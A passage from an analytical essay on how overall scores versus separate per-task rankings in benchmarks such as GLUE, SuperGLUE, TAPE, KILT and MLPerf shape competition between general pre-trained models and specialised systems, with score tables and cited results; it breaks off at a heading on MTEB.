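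Leaderboard teams soon adopted the idea. For WNLI, RoBERTa's developers used a related training method, with separate software to list the nouns in each sentence, even though it meant discarding more than half of the training examples. By late July, according to *RoBERTa*, RoBERTa and MT-DNN had both reached 89.0% on the task, and XLNet had reached 90.4%.

Going from 65.1 to 90.4 on WNLI adds 2.8 points to the GLUE average. The WNLI test set has only 146 examples, so this took 37 more correct answers. Adding as much through MNLI, which has 20,000 test examples, would take about 5,000 more. RoBERTa's lead over XLNet was 0.1 points, which is equivalent to one or two correct answers on WNLI.

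Whether and when machines overtook people also depended on WNLI. If XLNet and RoBERTa had submitted the constant answer for that task, their averages would have been about 85.6 and 85.8, both below the human score of 87.1. But if WNLI is left out for both people and machines, the best system of May 2019 was already slightly ahead on the other eight tasks, at 86.2 against 85.9.

An equal-weight average can therefore make it very worthwhile to work on one neglected task. Leading teams also gave QNLI special treatment by comparing candidate answers with one another instead of judging each one separately. According to *RoBERTa*, this made the task significantly easier.

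Crediting the average with the invention itself would go too far, because Kocijan and colleagues were also working on the original Winograd challenge, which is several years older than GLUE. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) notes that WNLI came into common use only after the group had found a way to reformulate it. The average did give other teams a strong reason to adopt the method quickly. This work used data and training specific to one task, but it improved a copy of a shared model and did not help systems with their own architectures.

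### SuperGLUE's simple formats

GLUE's six designers and two colleagues released SuperGLUE in 2019. It has eight tasks, including RTE and a new version of the pronoun task without the misleading repeats. The others include several kinds of question answering, one task on word meanings and one on cause and effect. Seven tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples, and three of those have fewer than 1,000.

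The entry rules were as open as before. Wang and colleagues state that systems need not share any parameters across tasks or start from a common model. They again weighted the tasks equally.

The choice of tasks was less neutral. The designers chose from about 30 proposals and preferred tasks with simple inputs and outputs, to avoid encouraging entrants to build "complex task-specific model architectures". They also excluded tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as those based on medical notes or scientific papers, and some writing tasks, because automatic metrics are a poor measure of the results. These choices were sensible for a test of general English, but they removed many of the problems for which a purpose-built system would be most useful, so teams could still enter such a system but had little to gain from it.

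The designers also ran BERT on the remaining candidate tasks and dropped those on which it already did too well. The final set therefore suited BERT-like models in format but was hard for BERT itself. With a separate copy for each task, BERT averaged 69.0, and on the pronoun task it did slightly worse than always giving the same answer. Extra training on related datasets for four of the tasks raised the average to 71.5, compared with a human score of 89.8.

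Wang and colleagues also list the best results they knew of from other research for five of the tasks, and all five beat their own baseline. The largest gap is on COPA, where a system chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event. The outside result is 84.4 and the baseline 73.8. Using these five results would raise the baseline's average from 71.5 to about 73.8, although one of them comes from a slightly different test set.

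The COPA record also came from BERT. *SocialIQA* (2019), which gives the result as 83.4, describes fine-tuning BERT first on a large set of questions about social situations and then on COPA. Using SWAG instead, a dataset of similar size about how everyday situations continue, gave only 76.2. SuperGLUE's designers had also used SWAG to prepare BERT for COPA, so much of the gap between the record and their baseline probably came from a better choice of training data. The outside result on RTE came from MT-DNN, which also started from BERT. On these two tasks, then, the better system had more specialised training but the same architecture and starting point as the baseline.

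Models took slightly longer to surpass human performance on SuperGLUE than on GLUE. In January 2021, less than two years after SuperGLUE's release, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had done so.

### Can the average stand for general ability?

Microsoft's announcement called the result "an important milestone toward general AI". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes this as an example of what goes wrong when people treat a fixed set of datasets as a measure of general ability. It compares such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* story that has rooms for categories such as carrots and things that can tickle you, and claims to contain everything in the whole wide world.

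Raji and colleagues object mainly to how designers choose the tasks. GLUE's designers took existing datasets that other researchers found interesting, although one would expect a test of general language understanding to base its tasks on some theory of what understanding requires. Raji and colleagues point out that the resulting benchmark covers only English, neglects how context affects meaning, and mixes knowledge of language with knowledge of the world. They argue that adding more tasks would not help because any dataset is specific and limited.

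They also object to the average. They cite the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed in 2012 that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, while a person who wants to eat a wild mushroom might need 99% or more. In her view, people learn "nothing at all useful about generalization or impact" from an average over such datasets. This matters for task-specific systems because their value often depends on reaching a certain level on a single task. Raising accuracy on mushrooms from 80% to 99% could make a system safe to use, but it would add 2.1 points to a nine-task average.

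Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful and that a suite like GLUE can show whether a model performs well across the tasks it contains. They want benchmarks to cover concrete, well-defined tasks and recommend other methods for studying broader abilities, such as analysing a system's errors or testing it on systematically constructed examples. These proposals would be fairer to specialised systems, which would not lose marks for tasks they were never meant to do.

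SuperGLUE's designers have a good defence against the charge of claiming too much. Wang and colleagues describe it as a measure of progress towards general-purpose language technology for English, a narrower claim than Microsoft's. They also did not conclude from XLNet's score that machines now understood language as well as people. They noted that systems scored only 0.42 on GLUE's expert-written sentence pairs, where people scored 0.80, and that much remained to be done towards GLUE's broader goals. However, this does not explain why these particular tasks, equally weighted, should measure progress towards general-purpose technology.

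### The score, the tasks or pre-training

Researchers were already pre-training language models before GLUE existed. GLUE's own baselines used ELMo, and Radford and colleagues built on earlier work that had fine-tuned pre-trained language models to classify text. The new models also did well on datasets that were not part of any average, and an overall score cannot account for those results. On RACE, a set of school exam questions, GPT scored 59.0, compared with 53.3 for the best earlier system. BERT reached an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD, compared with 91.7 for the leading entry. On SWAG, BERT scored 86.3%, GPT 78.0% and the dataset creators' system 59.2%. But on a standard test of finding names in text, BERT scored 92.8, just below an existing system's 93.1.

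GLUE's choice of tasks probably made the change larger. If GLUE had published nine separate rankings, the jointly trained BiLSTM would still have beaten its separately trained counterpart on five tasks, lost on three and tied on one. The tasks' short inputs and simple labels also suited BERT, which needed only a new output layer for each task. A benchmark that included translation would have required much more work.

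The average therefore had a smaller role, mostly in choices between systems that shared a pre-trained model. It gave teams a reason to use multi-task training to improve RTE scores, and to work on a task with only a few dozen pronouns to resolve. It may also have helped pre-training to spread, because a gain of 7.7 points in a single number is easy to publicise. Raji and colleagues write that GLUE provided the first effective demonstration of BERT's success. They also warn that a popular benchmark can narrow research, as chess did in the 1960s when AI researchers concentrated on search methods and neglected other approaches. Researchers may have neglected task-specific architectures in a similar way after 2018, but nobody ran the same nine tasks without an average, and BERT's results alone would have persuaded many to switch.

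The treatment of WNLI gives some idea of the ranking's effect. Researchers who use GLUE for other purposes often leave the task out. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), which uses GLUE to compare training methods, describes this as standard practice because of the misleading repeats in the data. The teams competing for first place in 2019 had the same faulty data, but the task was worth up to 2.8 points to them.

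## TAPE: five protein tasks reported separately

TAPE (Tasks Assessing Protein Embeddings), a 2019 benchmark of five protein tasks, has a similar purpose to GLUE but no average score. It tests whether a model pre-trained once on a large collection of proteins is a good starting point for several tasks. It ranks systems on each task separately, so a system built for one task can come first on it without results on the other four.

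In *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE*, Rao, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) wanted to know whether the methods that let models like BERT learn a great deal from unlabelled text would also work on unlabelled proteins. A protein resembles text because it is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Databases contain many millions of these strings, but determining the shape of a single protein by experiment can take from weeks to years and cost over $200,000.

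### Five tasks and three kinds of input

In the first task, secondary structure, the system predicts whether each amino acid belongs to a helix, a strand or neither, and the score is accuracy. In contact prediction, the system predicts which amino acids are close together in the folded protein but far apart along the chain. The score is the share of its most confident predictions that are correct. In remote homology, the system predicts which of 1,195 overall shapes a protein has when the training data contain only distant relatives.

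The other two tasks come from protein engineering. For fluorescence, the system ranks variants of a glowing protein by brightness. It trains on variants with up to three mutations and is tested on variants with four or more. For stability, it ranks designed proteins by how well they keep their shape. Both tasks are scored with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated.

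TAPE's training sets range from about 8,700 to 53,700 examples, so none is as small as the one for GLUE's pronoun task. Shared models should therefore have less of an advantage from scarce data than they had on GLUE.

Rao and colleagues tested five pre-trained models. Three used standard designs (an LSTM, a Transformer and a ResNet) and were pre-trained on Pfam, a database of 31 million protein segments. The other two, UniRep and a model by Bepler and Berger, came from earlier research. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each task and fed its output into a further network chosen for that task. For secondary structure, they used the network from NetSurfP-2.0, an existing specialised system. The general models' entries therefore had task-specific weights and, for some tasks, a task-specific architecture.

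The main competitor was alignment, an older technique that lines a protein up with its relatives in a database to show which amino acids evolution has kept at each position and which it has replaced. Alignment is specific to proteins but useful for several tasks, and Rao and colleagues prepared its features differently for each task. A trivial baseline received only the amino acids.

### Alignment wins on two tasks

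The five task columns give TAPE's published scores. The last column is their average, which TAPE does not report, with alignment's two missing scores counted as zero.

| Method | Secondary structure | Contacts | Remote homology | Fluorescence | Stability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained LSTM | 0.75 | 0.39 | **0.26** | 0.67 | 0.69 | **0.55** |
| Pre-trained Transformer | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.21 | **0.68** | **0.73** | 0.54 |
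| UniRep | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.67 | **0.73** | 0.54 |
| Bepler and Berger | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Pre-trained ResNet | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.21 | **0.73** | 0.43 |
| Alignment | **0.80** | **0.64** | 0.09 | – | – | 0.31 |
| Amino acids only | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Rao and colleagues trained the LSTM, Transformer and ResNet with and without pre-training, and the pre-trained version scored higher in all 15 comparisons. Pre-training raised the Transformer's score from 0.22 to 0.68 on fluorescence and from −0.06 to 0.73 on stability. No model was best at every task. The ResNet tied for first on stability but scored only 0.21 on fluorescence.

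Alignment won by a wide margin on secondary structure and contacts, and complete specialised systems did better still, with NetSurfP-2.0 reaching 0.85 on secondary structure and RaptorX 0.69 on contacts. (Rao and colleagues compare RaptorX with a score of 0.49 for their own best model, but their main table gives 0.40. The higher figure matches the LSTM's score on short-range contacts, an easier test.) On remote homology, alignment did no better than the trivial baseline, yet DeepSF, a specialised system that used alignment, scored 0.41 against the LSTM's 0.26. DeepSF also used predicted secondary structure, which its developers found to be its most useful input.

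Specialised systems could also benefit from multi-task training. NetSurfP-2.0 learns secondary structure along with related properties, such as the angles between bonds, but its developers balanced the training to maximise its result on secondary structure. Rao and colleagues found in their experiments that the extra tasks added one to two percentage points.

The project's code page, songlab-cal's *tape neurips2019*, has five rankings. Alignment is first in two, tied for last in a third and absent from the other two. According to the page, these rankings are temporary and a proper leaderboard will follow soon. A copy of the successor page, ecosyste.ms' *Tasks Assessing Protein Embeddings (TAPE)*, still has the same notice and entries, although the project's last update was in December 2022.

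Neither the paper nor the code page explains why there is no overall score. Rao and colleagues argue that performance on one task does not capture everything a model has learned. That is a good reason to have five tasks, but GLUE's designers could have said the same and still published an average. The team may have kept the rankings separate on principle, or it may never have finished the leaderboard.

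### Filling the gaps

Alignment is the best method on two tasks but ranks sixth of seven by the average in the table, just ahead of the trivial baseline. The LSTM has the highest average but leads on only one task.

The result depends heavily on how alignment's two missing scores, both on the engineering tasks, are treated. Alignment searches a database for a protein's relatives. Rao and colleagues left it out of these tasks because the variants are so similar that the search returns the same relatives, and therefore the same features, for all of them. Giving alignment a zero is not entirely arbitrary, since features that are identical for every protein cannot be used to rank them.

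TAPE, though, always combined the alignment features with the amino acids. Amino acids alone scored 0.14 on fluorescence and 0.19 on stability, so these are more realistic values for alignment's missing scores. Using them raises alignment's average to 0.37, still below all five pre-trained models. More elaborate methods estimate missing scores from existing ones, but they would probably overestimate a technique that cannot do the task.

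Across the three tasks that every method attempted, alignment has the highest average, 0.51 compared with 0.47 for the LSTM. This average is a reasonable summary of those three tasks, but if benchmarks always left out tasks that some methods skipped, developers could raise their average by skipping tasks their system does badly.

Under open entry rules like GLUE's, a team could also combine different systems for different tasks. A team that used alignment for secondary structure and contacts, and the LSTM for everything else, would average 0.61 and take first place. Using NetSurfP-2.0, RaptorX and DeepSF for the first three tasks and the Transformer for the last two would raise the average to 0.67. An average would then have rewarded specialised systems, but only if a team combined several of them.

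Even if the table had no gaps, a plain average would have depended heavily on fluorescence and stability, the two tasks that alignment cannot do, because score ranges differ between tasks, as they did in decaNLP. The scores in the table span 0.54 on each of these two tasks but only 0.11 on secondary structure. Fluorescence alone accounts for about three quarters of the LSTM's lead over the ResNet in such an average.

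### Linear regression takes the lead

In NeurIPS's reviews of *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE* (2019), one reviewer worried that such large models might do worse than simpler ones, especially on the smaller tasks. A year later, *Is Transfer Learning Necessary for Protein Landscape Prediction?* (Shanehsazzadeh, Belanger and Dohan, 2020) tested simpler models on fluorescence and stability.

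On fluorescence, linear regression with about 5,000 parameters scored 0.69, against 0.68 for TAPE's best model. A small convolutional network, which looks for short patterns along the chain, also scored 0.69. On stability, the best single convolutional network scored 0.76 and a combination of three scored 0.79, against TAPE's 0.73. Linear regression scored only 0.49. Neither the regression nor the convolutional networks were pre-trained, and the networks were small enough to train in a free online notebook. TAPE's models had between 19 million and 182 million parameters.

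The success of linear regression is surprising because TAPE's simple baseline had scored only 0.14 on fluorescence. Shanehsazzadeh and colleagues explain that this baseline averaged over the whole chain, so it recorded how often each amino acid occurred but not where. All the proteins in the task are variants of one original, and the position of a mutation matters a lot. Much of the apparent benefit of pre-training on this task therefore came from comparing pre-trained models with models that used the data poorly. GLUE's separately trained baselines had the same problem.

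Fluorescence may also have little room for improvement. About two thirds of the test proteins are dark, and neither linear regression nor TAPE's models could rank them by brightness (the rank correlation was at most 0.05). Most of the overall score therefore comes from telling bright proteins from dark ones. In 2025, *PFMBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues) tested ESM-2, a pre-trained model with 650 million parameters, on a version of the task with the same numbers of training and test proteins, and it scored 0.68.

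Pre-training still helped when data were scarce. Shanehsazzadeh and colleagues added a third task, predicting how mutations affect an enzyme called β-lactamase. Trained on 80% of the data, their networks scored 0.87 and a fine-tuned model from the ESM family scored 0.89. With 1% of the data, their best small network scored 0.24, while an ESM model with fixed pre-trained weights scored 0.51. They concluded that pre-training may be most useful for tasks with few labelled examples, which fits the results on GLUE.

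ESM models were trained on 250 million protein sequences, about eight times as many as TAPE's models. Shanehsazzadeh and colleagues credit them with state-of-the-art results on contact prediction, secondary structure and remote homology, the three tasks on which specialised systems had beaten TAPE's models. Within about a year, larger pre-trained models had caught up with specialised systems on those three tasks, and small task-specific networks had caught up on the other two.

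TAPE, like GLUE, published separate scores for each task, so Shanehsazzadeh and colleagues could make a clear case from just two of its five tasks. But they made it in their own paper, and their models never appeared in TAPE's rankings.

Other researchers also picked the tasks that suited their question. *ProteinBERT* introduces a pre-trained model with about 16 million parameters and compares it with larger models on four of TAPE's five tasks, leaving out contact prediction. *Bag-of-words is competitive with sum-of-embeddings language-inspired representations on protein inference* uses three of the tasks and finds that simple counts of short amino-acid sequences do better than some neural networks without pre-training.

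### More tasks, but few specialists

Later benchmarks covered more of protein science. PEER, from 2022, has 14 tasks, according to Gao and colleagues. It includes versions of TAPE's five and adds others, such as predicting whether two proteins interact and where in the cell a protein ends up. Like TAPE, it tests general models that read the amino-acid sequence. *General Protein Pretraining or Domain-Specific Designs?* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier benchmarks and lists no architectures designed for a particular application in either TAPE or PEER.

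PFMBench is larger still, with 17 general models and 38 tasks. Gao and colleagues grouped the more reliable tasks by how similarly they ranked the models, then chose 11 to represent the groups. They summarize each model by its win rate, the share of tasks on which it beats ESM-2, leaving out three of the 11 tasks because the models did so poorly on them. ProTrek, trained on protein sequences, structures and written descriptions of function, has the highest win rate, 75%.

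One of the omitted tasks is a harder version of TAPE's stability task, on which ProTrek scores 0.05 and ESM-2 scores 0.32. Restoring all three omitted tasks barely changes ProTrek's win rate, which becomes 73% (8 of 11). But on a plain average of the 11 tasks, ESM-2 is marginally ahead, at 0.607 to 0.606. A win rate counts a large loss the same as a narrow one. Someone who needed to predict stability would see ProTrek's large loss on this task only in the separate scores.

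PFMBench also includes a result from ProteinGym, a large collection of mutation experiments summarized in a single score. ProTrek ranks eighth of nine on it. Alex Carlin, a blogger, objects to using ProteinGym as a single-number benchmark because it combines "nearly-unrelated tasks". Some of its experiments measure how a protein behaves with a particular molecule, and Carlin points out that there is no way to specify the molecule to a model like ESM. A system designed for a particular protein and molecule could use this information, but it would have no meaningful score on most of the collection.

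### General models against specialised ones

Yan and colleagues directly compare 18 pre-trained models with eight specialised models in Protap, a benchmark covering five applications. One application, predicting the effects of mutations, has no separate specialised models because general protein models are already the usual method.

Specialised models won by a large margin on two of the other four applications, predicting how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein and predicting a protein's function. On the third, predicting where an enzyme will cut a protein, the specialised model UniZyme matched or beat the general ones. On the fourth, which concerns drugs that make a cell destroy a chosen protein, the general architecture EGNN did well, while the two specialised models were among the weakest.

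The result on protein function needs some caution because the chart behind it shows five general architectures but leaves out ESM-2. ESM-2 scored 43.4 on the chart's measure, compared with 11.2 for the best of the five. Much of the specialised models' lead could therefore come from which models they were compared with. This concern doesn't apply to binding, where ESM-2 with fixed weights was no better than the best general architecture in the chart.

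The successful specialised models also used pre-training. KDBNet, a binding model, combines features from an ESM model with knowledge of where molecules attach to a particular family of proteins. DeepFRI, which predicts function, uses a network pre-trained on 10 million sequences from Pfam. Yan and colleagues observe that the strong specialised models combined pre-trained features with biological knowledge suited to the task. These models have task-specific architectures, but part of their ability comes from shared models.

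Protap also reports results for small general architectures trained from scratch on a single task. The table compares the much larger ESM-2 with one of them, the D-Transformer, which has 3.5 million parameters and uses a protein's three-dimensional structure.

| Application | Training examples | D-Transformer, no pre-training | ESM-2, fixed weights | ESM-2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where an enzyme cuts (AUC, higher is better) | 1,609 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.2 |
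| Strength of binding (squared error, lower is better) | 11,520 | 0.416 | 0.491 | 0.404 |
| Protein function (F-max, higher is better) | 23,760 | 19.6 | 49.8 | – |

The D-Transformer beat the fixed version of ESM-2 on the first two applications and lost narrowly to the fine-tuned version. It was 30 points behind on protein function. Pre-training therefore helped most on the application with the most training data, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain its benefit. Yan and colleagues suggest that pre-training captures evolutionary patterns, which are useful for predicting function, while interactions between molecules depend more on three-dimensional structure.

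### Pre-trained models spread without an average

Protein researchers adopted shared pre-trained models even though TAPE never combined its scores. One such model, ESM-2, still dominates many applications in bioengineering, according to Gao and colleagues. The adoption of these models makes it less likely that GLUE's average was essential to the spread of pre-trained language models. But Rao and colleagues say GLUE was instrumental in showing what pre-training could do, so its average may have helped persuade protein researchers too.

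Separate reporting made the strengths of specialised methods easy to see. A second NeurIPS reviewer praised TAPE for clearly showing where pre-trained models still did worse than classic methods. Rao and colleagues presented this gap as a "huge opportunity" for better architectures and asked machine learning researchers to work on it. The separate scores gave developers of general models a list of weaknesses to fix. It is much less clear whether they encouraged anyone to build specialised systems. NetSurfP-2.0, RaptorX and DeepSF existed before TAPE, and most of the specialised models in Protap are for applications that TAPE does not cover.

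It is easier to show that separate reporting helps people choose a method. A biologist who wanted to predict contacts in 2019 would have found that alignment ranked first on that task in TAPE, with a score of 0.64. The LSTM, which would have had the highest average score, scored 0.39 on contacts.

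## KILT and MLPerf: two benchmarks without an overall score

TAPE's designers gave no reason for leaving out an overall score. The designers of MLPerf, which compares the speed of AI hardware and software, considered a summary score and rejected it, partly because some chips are built for only certain kinds of work. KILT, a set of language tasks that require looking things up in Wikipedia, also reports each task separately, although its designers wanted to encourage general models.

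### One Wikipedia for eleven datasets

*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) brings together eleven existing datasets covering five tasks. In fact checking, a system decides whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. In entity linking, it finds the Wikipedia page for a name that appears in a text. In slot filling, it supplies a missing fact about something, such as where Albert Einstein studied. The other two tasks are answering questions using any part of Wikipedia and holding a conversation that draws on it.

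KILT's datasets originally used different versions of Wikipedia, so a developer who wanted one system for several of them had to process the encyclopedia several times. Petroni and colleagues matched the datasets to a single copy from August 2019, with 5.9 million articles, and put every example into the same format. This made shared models easier to build and test, regardless of how the benchmark was scored.

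Each dataset has its own metric, such as accuracy for fact checking and F1 for dialogue. KILT also has a stricter version of each metric, which gives credit for an answer only if the system ranks the right Wikipedia pages first. Petroni and colleagues note that the differences between tasks make them difficult to compare. Shavrina and Malykh observe that KILT does not calculate an overall result.

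### A shared model against tailored ones

The strongest general baseline was RAG, in which a retriever called DPR finds relevant passages and a pre-trained generator called BART uses them to write an answer. Petroni and colleagues fine-tuned RAG on KILT's tasks, using the same architecture, pre-trained starting point and Wikipedia index for every task.

Nine of the datasets also have a baseline tailored to the task. BLINK does only entity linking, and Transformer MemNet does only dialogue. For the other tasks, the best tailored baseline combines DPR with a version of BERT that labels a claim or marks the answer in a passage. This combination is also built from shared pre-trained models, but its output method and final weights are specific to a task. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published scores.

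| Dataset | Tailored system | Tailored, usual metric | RAG, usual metric | Tailored, right page required | RAG, right page required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | BERT + DPR | 69.7 | **86.3** | **58.6** | 53.5 |
| Entity linking (AIDA CoNLL-YAGO) | BLINK | **81.5** | 72.6 | **81.5** | 72.6 |
| Entity linking (WNED-WIKI) | BLINK | **80.2** | 48.1 | **80.2** | 48.1 |
| Entity linking (WNED-CWEB) | BLINK | **68.8** | 47.6 | **68.8** | 47.6 |
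| Slot filling (Zero Shot RE) | BERT + DPR | 6.9 | **44.7** | 4.5 | **36.8** |
| Questions (Natural Questions) | BERT + DPR | 38.6 | **44.4** | 32.0 | **32.7** |
| Questions (HotpotQA) | BERT + DPR | 11.3 | **27.0** | 0.7 | **3.2** |
| Questions (TriviaQA) | BERT + DPR | 70.4 | **71.3** | 34.5 | **38.1** |
| Dialogue (Wizard of Wikipedia) | Transformer MemNet | 11.9 | **13.1** | 2.2 | **8.8** |
| **Average** | | 48.8 | **50.6** | **40.3** | 37.9 |

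RAG won on six of the nine datasets by the usual metrics. BLINK won on all three entity-linking datasets, by 9 points on the one with training examples and by 32 and 21 points on the two without.

The winner on fact checking depends on whether the system has to find the evidence. RAG gave the right verdict more often, but the tailored system was better at finding the right page. Even without looking anything up, BART also beat the tailored system on accuracy, 78.9% to 69.7%. Someone who wants a fact checker that can justify its verdicts would therefore learn more from the stricter metric.

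Some of the other tailored systems that RAG beat were weak. On Zero Shot RE and HotpotQA, the tailored system used a BERT reader trained on a different question-answering dataset. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run systems designed for HotpotQA's multi-step questions, the best of which scored well above their general models. They also point out that on Zero Shot RE, looking up the subject's name among Wikipedia's titles would always find the right page. They left out such shortcuts to test whether a general model could extract the facts from text.

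An average would have made the result look simpler than it is. RAG leads by 1.8 points on the usual metrics, but the tailored systems lead by 2.4 points when systems must also find the right page. Without one dataset, Zero Shot RE, the tailored systems would lead on the usual metrics too, averaging 54.0 to RAG's 51.3.

The separate results show that a shared model can beat tailored systems on many tasks, so shared models can displace specialised ones without an overall score. Such a score could still speed up the change, or extend it to tasks such as entity linking, where the specialised system is better. The results do not show whether it would, because RAG already existed and they appeared in the paper that introduced KILT, before a ranking could have influenced anyone.

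Joint training also helped, even though KILT has no overall score to reward it. Petroni and colleagues trained a single retriever on eight of KILT's datasets. It ranked 59% of the right pages first on Natural Questions and 61% on TriviaQA, compared with 54% and 44% for the original DPR retriever, which had learned from those two datasets. The new retriever did better on the other datasets too, but it still reached only 5% on WNED-WIKI, compared with BLINK's 80%. Petroni and colleagues concluded that a good general system would probably need some of BLINK's awareness of entities.

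Later researchers used KILT for both broad and narrow projects. *CorpusBrain* (2022) pre-trained one retrieval model for knowledge-intensive tasks in general. *GripRank* (2023) covered only three of the five tasks: slot filling, question answering and dialogue. GripRank would have had no score if KILT had scored systems by their average across all the tasks.

### Why MLPerf has no summary score

MLPerf compares computer systems, meaning chips together with their software. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality, and MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model. In the main "closed" division, all entrants must use an equivalent model, so a task-specific entry here is a chip or software optimised for certain workloads.

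Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, accept that a single score might be desirable for comparing systems, but give two reasons against it. First, users run such different applications that no set of weights would represent them all. Second, a summary score becomes less meaningful when companies leave out some of the tests, which they may do for good reasons, since some models cannot be trained at the scale of the largest systems and some processors target only certain applications.

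Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, make the case for specialised chips more directly. They argue that if a company has optimised its system for vision and is not trying to sell it for translation, "averaging the results across all tasks makes no sense". Companies may therefore enter any subset of MLPerf's tests. Reddi and colleagues contrast this with SPEC CPU, an older processor benchmark that requires results on every component. They consider that requirement logical for a general-purpose processor, which has to run any program, but not for machine-learning systems, which are often highly specialised.

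The first round of MLPerf Inference, in 2019, had two models for classifying images, two for detecting objects and one for translation. Each could run in four scenarios, such as answering one request at a time or processing a large batch. In the one-at-a-time scenario, the closed division had 19 results for the image model ResNet-50 but only two for translation. If MLPerf had required all five models, at most two systems could have received an overall score in that scenario. In the scenario for several simultaneous streams, no system could have received one, because nobody entered the translation model.

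Some companies would probably have added the missing results if the rules had required them, so these figures overstate how many systems a stricter rule would have excluded. But the extra work would have been a burden, especially for a small company whose customers didn't need translation. The entries included fixed-function chips as well as ordinary processors and graphics chips.

It is still common for entrants to cover only some of the workloads. Kanter's *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) counts 24 organisations in the round published in April 2026. He calls this a record, although insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) gives 27 for the round before. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that NVIDIA's was the only platform with results for every model. AMD, for example, submitted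 no results for the language model DeepSeek-R1, and Google did not enter its newest AI chip at all.

### GEM and conflicting metrics

GEM, a benchmark for generating text, also has no single overall score, but for a different reason. In *The GEM Benchmark*, Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues (2021) argue that one metric cannot describe the quality of a text even on a single task. ROUGE, for example, can give a high score to a fluent but false summary, and it tends to favour longer summaries. Metrics also disagreed in their own results. Among four systems compared on describing restaurants, the general model T5 came last on METEOR, which compares words with a reference text, but second on BLEURT, which learns from human ratings. TGen, which has an architecture designed for this kind of writing, came second on METEOR and first on BLEURT. Instead of a traditional leaderboard, they built an interactive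 chart in which readers can choose the tasks and metrics that matter to them. Averaging scores across tasks would not solve the problem they describe, and neither would ranking systems separately on each task by one metric.

### The costs of leaving out the total

Without an official total, readers have to do more work to compare systems. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all claimed top places in the April round, though they had used different models, scenarios and system sizes, and each emphasised the figures that suited it. Blocks and Files' *MLPerf storage benchmark* warns that comparing vendors on a related data storage test "requires careful study".

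Partial entry also lets a company skip a test on which it expects to do badly, though outsiders usually cannot tell whether that is the reason. When Kim asked AMD about DeepSeek-R1, the company said that it intended to submit results. *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Inference v6.1 Submission* (Mathews, 2026) reports that it did so in the next round. The visible gap may have put pressure on AMD, or the company may just have needed more time. Research papers raise the same difficulty. GripRank's choice of three KILT tasks may suit its method, but its results do not show how it would have done on the other two.

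People also name overall winners and add up results themselves. Kim's headline calls NVIDIA the winner of MLPerf, although the benchmark has no overall winner. NVIDIA counts 291 MLPerf training and inference "wins" since 2018, nine times as many as all other submitters combined. This count ignores the size of each win and favours companies that enter many tests. A chip built for one workload could be the fastest at it in every round and still earn far fewer than 291 wins.

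MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, has some control over such claims. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to use the MLPerf name only to represent their scores accurately. But an accurate count of wins can still mislead readers about how systems compare. MLCommons also gives companies space to describe their own results. In the *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), AMD begins by calling its entry the company's "most comprehensive" so far. Covering many workloads is evidently a selling point even when no score requires it.

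Even Mattson and colleagues used an average to describe progress. They report that the best results for 16-chip systems became 1.3 times faster on average between the first two rounds of MLPerf Training, six months apart, on unchanged hardware and despite some higher quality targets. This average is easier to defend than a ranking because it compares each test with its own earlier result and does not penalise a company for skipping a test. The speedup also suggests that separate results were enough to keep companies competing, although they had commercial reasons to make their software faster anyway.

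*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which presents the AlgoPerf benchmark for training algorithms, argues for summarising results across workloads. It accepts that separate times are useful to someone who cares about one workload, but calls them "too detailed in most situations". One reason it gives for summarising is to track progress from year to year.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes how AlgoPerf combines the times. For each algorithm, the organisers calculate

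ρ(τ) = the share of workloads on which it reaches the target within τ times the fastest competitor's time.

The overall score is the average of ρ(τ) as τ rises from 1 to a fixed limit. An algorithm that is fastest on every workload scores 1. With ten workloads, an algorithm that is fastest on one and fails on the other nine would score 0.1. This may be reasonable for training algorithms, since people usually want one that works on new problems. Applied to MLPerf, the same formula would put a very fast vision chip near the bottom because it could not run workloads its buyers don't need.

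### Models and products

The lack of an overall score affects the two benchmarks differently because specialisation has a different role in each. Every KILT task has text as input and output, so one model can attempt all eleven datasets, and a developer with a general model has little reason to leave any out. As in TAPE, the separate scores mainly show where a tailored system, such as BLINK, is still better than a general one.

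A company that makes a specialised chip has usually chosen its market before it enters MLPerf. The chip may not run some of the models well, and adding support for them could make it more expensive or slower at its main job. A low overall rank could then cost the company sales to customers for whom the chip is the best choice. The companies that shaped MLPerf also had an interest in avoiding an overall ranking, since separate rankings give each company more chances to come first. Employees of Google, Intel, NVIDIA and the chip start-up Cerebras helped write the training paper. The paper's argument about weights is still good, since a buyer who needs only translation should give every other test a weight of zero.

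MLPerf's rules made it easier for specialised chips to compete, but there is little sign that the rules caused companies to build such chips. Reddi and colleagues cite estimates that more than 100 companies were already working on specialised inference chips when the benchmark began.

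## MTEB: text-embedding models under an average and then a vote

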